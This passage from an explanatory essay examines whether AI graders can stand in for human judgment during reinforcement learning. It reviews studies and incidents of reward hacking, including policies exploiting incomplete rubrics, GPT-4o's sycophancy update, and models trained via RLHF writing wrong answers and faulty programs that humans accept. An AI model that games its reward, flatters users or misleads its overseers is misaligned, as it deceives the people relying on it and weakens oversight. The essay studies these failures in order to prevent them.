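Human checks provide better evidence of success, but they are less common. In Goel's study of research plans, experts mostly preferred the trained model's plans. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a blinded comparison in which non-expert annotators preferred the trained policy's answers in 50.7% of cases and the starting model's in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. By majority vote, four AI judges preferred the trained policy's answers in 63.3% of cases and the starting model's in 13.3%. Excluding ties, people chose the trained policy's answers in 85% of cases and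 the AI judges in 83%. The comparison was small, and the paper presents it only as a check on the direction of the result.

Training can also succeed with a judge that keeps learning. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to estimate whether an answer came from a set of reference answers, and rewards the policy for answers that pass as one of them. This matched or exceeded training on checkable rewards in arithmetic, code and chemistry. The method also produced grant abstracts that fooled both AI judges and human experts more often than those from strong baselines. An abstract that passes for a real one may not describe good research, but it is unlikely to have defects that an expert would notice at once. The researchers found that the judge had to keep training alongside the policy, so the results are little evidence in favour of frozen graders.

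Another partial success comes from Bansal and colleagues, who trained a policy to retrieve information and answer questions, changing only the reward between runs. Only a reward with an expert-derived rubric improved both of their measures of retrieval. To check that the policy had not merely learned to score well with its own judge, they had two other AI judges score the answers without the rubric, and the gains remained. Faults peculiar to the training judge therefore can't explain the gains, though faults shared by all the judges still could.

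### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

The closest comparison with Liu's experiment is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from the data company Scale AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a relatively weak model, and in others it was gpt-oss-120b, which had approved the refusals in Liu's study. The judge ruled separately on each rubric item. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the policies' answers. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as closely as human graders agreed with one another in earlier studies.

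The researchers calculated how often all three panel members rejected a rubric item that the training judge had newly started to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend.

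Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, showed the same pattern for the medical runs. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

This is good evidence that a strong judge can train a small policy without the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw with their non-reasoning judges. Scoring with separate rubric items may explain why no refusals appeared, since a refusal contains none of the facts that a medical rubric lists. The medical runs were also shorter than Liu's, so more training might have exposed other faults.

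However, the rubrics were themselves a problem. The models on the panel preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b on 85.8% of the medical questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they compared answers without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

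The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should include and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. The trained policy's answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Overall quality on medical questions, scored without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini.

A reader without medical training would probably notice the extra length, though spotting the false claims could take an expert. But Mahmoud and colleagues used AI judges for both comparisons, so it is uncertain whether patients or doctors would also have preferred the untrained policy's answers.

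## What human readers notice that graders do not, and what both miss

A human reader would probably have marked down the medical answers in Mahmoud's experiment for being too long, but might have missed their false claims. The table sorts faults by who catches them, with an example of each kind.

| | A human reader catches it | A human reader misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader catches it | A wrong step in a written piece of reasoning | A false statement that takes a web search to disprove |
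| The grader misses it | Constant flattery from a chatbot | A faulty program that passes every test the reader tries |

In the bottom left cell, premise (1) holds and premise (3) fails. In the right-hand column, premise (1) fails, at least for the reader in question.

The top left cell is the least controversial. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to look for wrong steps in AI-written reasoning. A human inspector confirmed an error in all 180 responses the model had flagged, and found an error in 1 of 30 that it had passed. The inspector could see the model's verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement, and with only 30 checks, the true share of passed responses with errors could be as high as 17%.

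### An update that users liked at first

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a grader, the company's primary reward signal, had been limiting this tendency until an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began rolling it back on 28 April.

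The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.85 to 0.76. If it counts for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.75. Training then reinforces flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the frank reply higher and the thumbs signal may predict users' clicks perfectly.

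Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up clicks, and that this model was probably too easy to over-optimize. He also quotes John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as happens with thumbs-up clicks. A paid labeller who reads a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the model's compliments.

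Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Lambert estimates OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and he thinks researchers find it hard to let a gut feeling outweigh so many good numbers.

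The testers may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it anyway because users in the tests had come back more often. In both accounts, people who spent time talking to the model sensed a problem that the measurements did not show.

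However, the favourable measurements also came from people. Users clicked the thumbs-up button and preferred the new model in the tests. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that people began complaining about the praise within days of the release. Users probably enjoy flattery in a single reply to their own question, but find it tiresome or absurd when it keeps coming or when a stranger posts an example online.

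Some users seem not to have minded. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, describes emails that reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, before this update. The senders said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as no person ever had. Whether a human reader notices a fault can therefore depend on whether the reader is the person being flattered, a labeller who sees one reply, or a tester who talks to the model for hours.

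Automated checks can later catch a fault that at first only human readers noticed. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. The article also cites independent studies that found later models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions. Automated checks can cover sycophancy now that people know to look for it, but the testers had to notice it without such a check.

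### Goblins

Some faults are visible only across many outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes lines that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins." Someone who read that line once would probably find it harmless or even charming, as OpenAI remarks.

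The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

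Staff and users noticed a larger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

OpenAI's researchers then found the cause with help from Codex, the company's coding assistant, which they used to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. That reward applied only when the model was told to be nerdy, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction.

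OpenAI concluded that the model's habit of mentioning goblins had spread from one setting to the others. Later training can strengthen such a habit, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for it to imitate. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the researchers found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention goblins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), people outside the company soon spotted the instruction.

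A person who read a random sample could easily have missed the early increase. OpenAI doesn't say how common the metaphors were, but suppose that 1 response in 1,000 mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1. A rise of 175% would bring this to 2.75 in 1,000. Someone who read 1,000 responses from each model would expect one goblin from the old model and about three from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need to read about 5,000 from each to be fairly confident of an increase.

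A program can count a word in millions of responses, but somebody has to suggest the word. Choosing which responses to read also helps people notice it. If Nerdy accounted for the same share of mentions at that rate, about 7% of its responses would contain a goblin, and a person who read 50 of them would see three or four.

The case shows the value of a reader who notices new faults, but it is weaker evidence that people should score outputs one at a time. A labeller who saw one goblin might have approved it, and an accurate grader trained on such labels would have approved it too, because the fault is apparent only when outputs are compared.

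OpenAI reported both the flattery and the goblins itself, and its accounts describe people noticing faults in released or nearly released models. They don't show how soon someone reading outputs during training would have noticed, although Codex's comparison of training outputs shows that the goblins were there to find. Developers are also more likely to publish accounts of faults that somebody eventually caught, so these cases can't show how often people miss a fault entirely.

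Liu and colleagues discovered their trained policy's refusals by reading its outputs. People have also found faults in the data used to build graders. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, but people found it only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. A test set taken from the same data would have contained the same bug. Even with a clean test set, accuracy can fall very little when the data is faulty. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels in another dataset, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

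### Wrong answers that persuade readers

Human readers can't catch a fault that persuades them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes such faults more common. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which outputs came from which stage. These judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

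Training made people approve more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output.

| Task | Reward used in training | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
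| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming result is the clearest example of a grader that misses the same errors people miss. In a pilot study, people mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests and running them. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded a program during training if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The trained policy learned to write faulty programs that could pass all the tests people devised, even though it had no access to those tests. Its programs were also harder to read, so people had to rely on testing even more. They spent slightly longer judging these programs than programs written before training, but made more mistakes.

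If people had scored every program during training as they did in the study, they would probably have rewarded many of the same faults. The grader roughly matched human judgment, as premise (3) requires, but human judgment was wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate, and wrong ones misled people far less often.

The question-answering results are more disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy had received only the opening of each story. In about 87% of cases, the opening didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models had not received the story at all. It is unsurprising that the policy learned to persuade when it had so little chance of learning to answer correctly.

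Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question experiments with the full stories and a newer model, which they allowed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they withheld the full stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were too long for the policy to receive in full, but did not rerun the programming experiment.

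*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argued that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies, and that people with little time can't check long texts either. But a competent developer would probably fix a pipeline in which both the policy and the grader lack information they need. The critique therefore greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

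It weakens the most relevant finding less. Participants had access to the story and still accepted most of the wrong answers after training. A typical story takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but they had only three. Other people, who had no time limit, supplied the correct answers, so a patient reader could have caught many of these errors.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training on feedback can raise approval while making responses less honest. The share of responses with the top rating rose to more than 80%, but on one benchmark the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

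Noticing errors takes expertise as well as time. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) asked ten experts to assess AI answers about research papers. All ten pointed out some kind of wrong answer without prompting, and five worried about plausible errors that would mislead non-experts. An expert could therefore notice an error that a non-expert reader would miss.

In other cases, people misjudge behaviour because what they see is misleading. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The viewers sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. More viewers would probably have made the same mistake, but a second camera might have prevented it.

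Lang and Forré propose a remedy that uses what people believed they were seeing. They treat a person's score as the sum of the features the person thinks are present, each weighted by how much they value it. Suppose someone gives the hovering hand a high score because they think it has grasped the ball. A developer who knows this can count the score as evidence that grasping is good instead of rewarding hovering. The paper works out when enough such scores would reveal what people value, but it has no experiments. Developers would also need a good model of people's mistaken beliefs.

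Asking people to explain their verdicts may not reveal whether they read carefully. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers. In a fifth of the trials, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it said Lucifer was a planet.

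This experiment suggests that a confident explanation is weak evidence that someone chose carefully. It doesn't show that people overlook faults when they first compare two answers, because they made their original choices before the swap. Many of the pairs may also have been closely matched.

AI judges had a different weakness in Wu's tests: they gave in to pressure. Nine of the 15 judges almost always noticed when Wu attributed the wrong choice to them, as long as they could see their earlier answer. But when Wu named their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the typical judge did so about 91% of the time.

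### Errors that AI raters find

For some tasks, AI raters already catch more errors than people do. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared the two on judging whether 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence, and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its rating, and the share of runs that agreed became its confidence. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it matched the verdict of high-quality human raters.

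| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with people rating the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI rater had found | 91.3% |

In the two combined methods, people rated only the 280 sentences on which the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower. On these sentences, the majority vote of several people was correct 71.3% of the time, and the AI rater was correct 60.5% of the time. On the other 1,638 sentences, the published figures imply that the AI rater was correct about 92% of the time and the majority vote about 82%.

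For the uncertain sentences, the study gives enough detail to estimate all four cells of the table. One person working without help was right 71.3% of the time when the AI rater was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong, which yields roughly the following shares.

| | The person is right | The person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rater is right | 43% | 17% |
| The AI rater is wrong | 24% | 15% |

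People did somewhat worse on the sentences the AI rater got wrong, but they still judged most of them correctly. So people and the AI rater made partly different mistakes, which is why combining their verdicts helped. The table counts correct verdicts on both accurate and false sentences, so it doesn't directly show how many false sentences each rater caught.

Help from the AI rater could also make people less accurate. When they saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly but tended to follow it when it was wrong. Showing them only its search results and selected quotations avoided this problem. But in a later round, when practice had raised the accuracy of people working alone from 75.1% to 82.7%, this evidence no longer helped people on the uncertain sentences. Showing people the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate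 than they were without help.

An earlier attempt to combine people with AI was less successful. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in AI-written code, did better than individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

These comparisons favour the AI rater partly because the people in Jain's study were online workers with no special skill in checking facts. The verdicts that counted as correct came from better human raters. The AI rater is a good substitute for quick human reading of factual claims, but the study doesn't show that it can replace careful human reading.

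It also provides little evidence about training, since nobody had trained a policy against the AI rater. Jain and colleagues sent people the sentences on which the rater was unsure, but the published figures imply that it was confident in about 125 of its 236 mistakes, so people never saw those sentences in the combined methods. A policy trained against this rater could plausibly learn to write false statements that the rater confidently approves, and then an even smaller share of the rater's mistakes would reach a person.

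### The cells that bear on substitution

The only faults that count against replacing human readers with a grader are those that people catch and the grader misses. Developers lose nothing by the replacement when both catch a fault, and they gain when only the grader does. When both miss a fault, having the same people read more outputs would not help. Slower reading, experts or better evidence might help, but that is a reason to improve human judgment before building a grader from it.

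Training can make faults that the grader misses common, even if they start out rare, so the important figure is the share of these faults that people would catch in the trained policy's outputs. People caught close to 100% of the refusals in Liu's experiment, but in Wen's they rejected only 30% to 52% of the wrong outputs after training. The share depends on the task, the grader and how long people have to read, so no single experiment can give a figure for reinforcement learning in general.

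A good enough grader would make even this share irrelevant. In an online discussion with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a commenter argued that an AI system might one day predict exactly what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. The commenter added that a real committee could be easier to manipulate than a prediction of one. The researchers replied that people would have to check whether the prediction was accurate. They accepted that people could do less after a successful check, but said some human involvement would still be needed because values change.

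The commenter is right that a perfect prediction would make the meeting unnecessary, but developers also have to choose whose judgment to predict. Early users' preferences supported launching the GPT-4o update and expert testers' unease counted against it, so even a perfect prediction would have depended on which group the developers chose.

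## Keeping the grader tied to human judgment during training

A grader that accurately predicts human verdicts before training can become unreliable as the policy's outputs change. Developers can collect new human judgments throughout training or try to rely on the ones they already have. A grader that keeps needing new judgments hasn't fully replaced human readers.

### Fresh labels on current outputs

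Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when the judgments stop early. In one variant of their experiments, the reward model learned only from comparisons of clips from the beginning of training. A program replaced the contractors in this test and always picked the clip with the higher true reward on the task.

In the Atari game Pong, which resembles table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

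The failure came from labelling the wrong clips, not from labelling errors, since the program made none. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the reward model probably learned much more about losing than about winning from the early clips. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

Anyone who watched a whole game would notice an endless volley, but a contractor who saw only one or two seconds of it would think it was ordinary play. Fresh labels therefore help most when people see enough of each output to recognise what has gone wrong.

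In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked for labels less often as training went on, at a rate roughly inversely proportional to elapsed training time, so each doubling of training time added roughly the same number of labels. They wanted the reward model to be good from the start and still able to adapt later. They blamed one simulated robot's irregular progress on a contractor who had departed from the usual labelling schedule.

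### Repeated rounds of labelling

Developers of language models often collect fresh labels in rounds, a practice called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each round, the latest policy writes pairs of responses, people choose between them, and developers fit a new reward model and train the policy against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds, using a reference grader with 7 billion parameters instead of people to give preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

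In the first round, heavy optimization pushed the policy's reference scores below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive even at that distance if each round started again from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design the researchers tried.

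The best reward models learned from the labels of all rounds together. By the fourth round they had four times as many labels as in the first, so the improvement could have come from having more labels rather than fresher ones. But Wolf and colleagues also tried using only the newest labels. This did somewhat worse than pooling, but it avoided the first round's collapse with no more labels than the first round had, so fresh labels seem to help even without a larger number of them. The 2019 summarisation experiments also suggest this, since real labellers preferred the policy trained on fresh labels when the number of labels was equal.

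Fresh labels can repair a grader without repairing the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average reference score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which left later training with few different outputs to learn from. Blending each new policy with its predecessor helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Starting again from the original model was most reliable, but it discards earlier progress and limits how far the policy can improve. A developer who discovers a fault late may therefore have to discard the run.

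Late labelling has another disadvantage when people compare pairs. A comparison can teach a reward model that a defect is bad only if exactly one of the two outputs has it. In the earlier example of summaries without verbs, bad outputs made up 0.4%, 18% or 97% of the policy's outputs, depending on the strength of the penalty. In 1,000 random pairs from each of these policies, about 8, 295 and 58 pairs would contain exactly one bad summary. When nearly every output is bad, most comparisons are between two bad summaries, so the reward model can't learn from them that the shared defect is bad. A developer can avoid this by pairing current outputs with older ones.

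### Getting more from old labels

New labels cost money and time, so several methods try to update the grader without them. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. If a comparison contains outputs A and B, its weight is

w = (π(A)/π0(A)) · (π(B)/π0(B)),

where π is the current policy and π0 the starting model. If the policy has become twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair counts six times as much as before. The researchers retrain the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples and then continue training the policy.

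With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, according to a reference grader. On chat requests, a slightly larger policy improved only from 66.1% to 69.5%. Total training time rose by about a fifth.

However, the method also changes the KL penalty to measure the policy's distance from where it was when the reward model was last retrained, which lets the policy move further from the original model. In a single run, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the penalty's reference point without retraining the reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further, and the better reward model can account for only the rest.

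The reweighting was also much weaker than the formula suggests. With the full weights, a few comparisons would dominate, and the method's theoretical error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. The researchers therefore raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a comparison that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce than the starting model keeps about 90% of its original weight.

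Stronger weights would not solve the deeper problem, because reweighting can't add comparisons that nobody collected. The starting model would practically never have written the "pls halp" summary of the broken fridge, so its outputs would include no similar summary to weight more heavily. The gains also seemed to run out. In one run with more retraining, the win rate rose only from 74.4% in the fourth stage to 74.9% in the fifth.

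*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, a method that gives the reward model information from inside the policy. As a language model processes text, its layers produce lists of numbers called hidden states. R2M feeds the hidden states from the policy's last layer into the reward model and gives them more influence as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M also retrains the small part of the reward model that combines these numbers and produces the score. The labels for this retraining come from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one.

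R2M raised the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, it raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. The responses became shorter, so padding doesn't explain the gain. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, which suggests that the hidden states carry useful information.

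Self-labelling was less reliable without the hidden states, raising the chat win rate to 31.0% but lowering the summary win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%. Self-labelling can reinforce the reward model's mistakes, which would fit this drop. If the reward model gives its highest score to a summary without verbs, the next update treats that summary as the better one. R2M labels its pairs the same way, so the hidden states would have to expose the mistake before the update reinforced it. The paper's main results don't test this and include no human evaluation.

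### Limits on movement

A developer can also keep the grader fixed and restrict the policy, either with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. Both methods avoid the need for new labels during training but give up some improvement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) measured how much improvement is lost by relying on the penalty alone. The study repeated Gao's design with open-source models and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In those runs, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and the policy then improved significantly less. With several reward models combined cautiously, a weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no noticeable loss.

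The penalty can also be too strong. Ackermann and colleagues found that their ordinary training runs did better with a slightly weaker penalty than the one in their main comparison. With some graders, the penalty fails altogether. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, and none protected their non-reasoning judge.

Stopping early gives up a larger share of the possible gain as graders improve. In the invented curves based on Gao's formula, a developer who stops at 5 nats keeps about 85% of the best possible gain with the weaker grader. With the better grader, quality peaks much later, so the developer keeps only about 55%.

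The developer also has to find the right place to stop, and can't do so from the grader's score. A stopping point from an earlier project might work for a similar one, since Gao's two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same distance, but that is weak evidence. Stopping at the right place also doesn't remove faults that spread alongside improvements, as in the robot experiment with the wrong drawer.

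### Several graders

If one reward model overrates an output by accident, another may not. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying the random starting values in the scoring layer and the order of the data. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement between the models.

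The invented scores below show how these rules behave. The final column subtracts half the variance.

| Summary | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| No verbs | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

One faulty reward model is enough to raise the padded summary's average score above the good summary's. Both cautious rules correct this. But all three rules rank the summary without verbs above the good one, because every reward model overrates it.

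When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but the average did when some labels were wrong. With these wrong labels, the cautious rules produced a final reference score up to about 75% higher than a single reward model did. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed the small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. Four or five reward models seemed to be enough.

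When a quarter of the labels were reversed, training against the average increased the variance among the reward models' scores about 2.5 times, while training with the variance penalty increased it by only about 20%. The policy trained on the average had apparently moved towards outputs that some reward models overrated and others did not.

Coste and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score protects a policy only if at least one reward model does not overrate the output. Their five reward models used the same labels and the same pretrained model, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. The random label errors may have made taking the lowest score look more effective than it would be against faults that most labellers reward, such as excess length. Wolf and colleagues cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues with a more cautious subtitle, which states that ensembles of reward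 models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

More varied graders don't always help. Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds, each trained on outputs from different policies. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone. At 160 million, using either the average or the lowest score came close to the results of pooling all the labels. Judges from different companies can also make the same mistakes, as they did in Zhou's mathematics experiment.

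### Retraining on outputs that fool the grader

A more deliberate approach is to search for outputs that the grader overrates, label them correctly, and retrain the grader on them. Researchers call this adversarial training, and it is how the network learned to read altered handwritten digits. Iterated RLHF does something similar without a separate search, because the policy already produces overrated outputs as it trains.

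People usually have to supply the correct labels, but a program can sometimes do it. For example, it can take a good summary, delete its verbs or repeat its names, and label the damaged version as the worse of the two. It can produce thousands of such pairs without anyone reading them. This works only for faults somebody has already thought of, and only if the alteration reliably makes the output worse.

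Correcting one of the grader's mistakes also leaves any others in place. In the earlier worked example, a rare class of bad outputs that the grader overrated by 3 points took over once the penalty weight β fell below about 0.26. Suppose retraining fixes this mistake completely, but the grader also overrates another equally rare class by 2 points. That class takes over once β falls below about 0.17. The correction lets the developer train harder but doesn't make unlimited training safe. Remaining mistakes like this may be why some overoptimization remained after four rounds of fresh labels in Wolf's experiment.

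Knowing about a fault doesn't guarantee a fix, as Liu and colleagues found when they rewrote their reference grader's instructions. Training a policy against any detector tends to favour the faults the detector misses, because only those still earn a high score.

### Choosing what people read

If people can read only a small share of the outputs, it matters a great deal how developers choose them. Suppose a policy writes a million outputs and people have time to read 1,000. Each of three faults appears in 100 of the outputs. The main grader overrates outputs with the first fault, but a second grader catches it. Both graders overrate outputs with the second fault. Both give similar, ordinary scores to outputs with the third. Every output that the main grader overrates is among the 10,000 it scores highest, and every output on which the graders disagree is among the 10,000 with the largest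 gaps between their scores.

| How the developer picks 1,000 outputs | Only the main grader overrates it | Both graders overrate it | Ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all outputs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At random from the 10,000 highest scores | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| At random from the 10,000 largest disagreements | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 high scores, 300 disagreements, 200 at random | 8 | 5 | 0.02 |

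The figures are the expected number of faulty outputs that people would read. If people read randomly chosen outputs, they have about a 10% chance of seeing any particular fault. Reading high-scoring outputs makes them almost certain to see both faults that the main grader overrates. These are the faults that training is most likely to spread, so reading high-scoring outputs is a sensible default.

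Disagreement between graders helps find individual mistakes but not the mistakes they share. A single grader's uncertainty can also miss mistakes. The AI fact-checker in Jain's study was confident in more than half of its errors. To choose clips for labelling, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and sent people the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. This gave worse results than random choice on some tasks. They describe the method as a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose the comparisons whose answers were most useful for the reward model.

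Novelty is another possible guide. Developers who use a KL penalty already compute how much more likely the policy is to write an output than the starting model was. The original test set could hardly have covered outputs with very high ratios, and the overoptimized Reddit summaries would have stood out by this measure. But a high ratio may also mean the policy has learned something useful, and some harmful faults aren't new. The robot in the drawer experiment was already opening the wrong drawer before training, so a search for novel behaviour could have missed a failure that a few random videos would probably have shown.

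A developer therefore has reason to keep having people read some randomly chosen outputs. This also gives an unbiased estimate of how common a fault is across all outputs, which reading only the highest-scoring ones can't. If 1,000 random outputs contain no example of a fault, the fault's true rate is probably below 0.3%.

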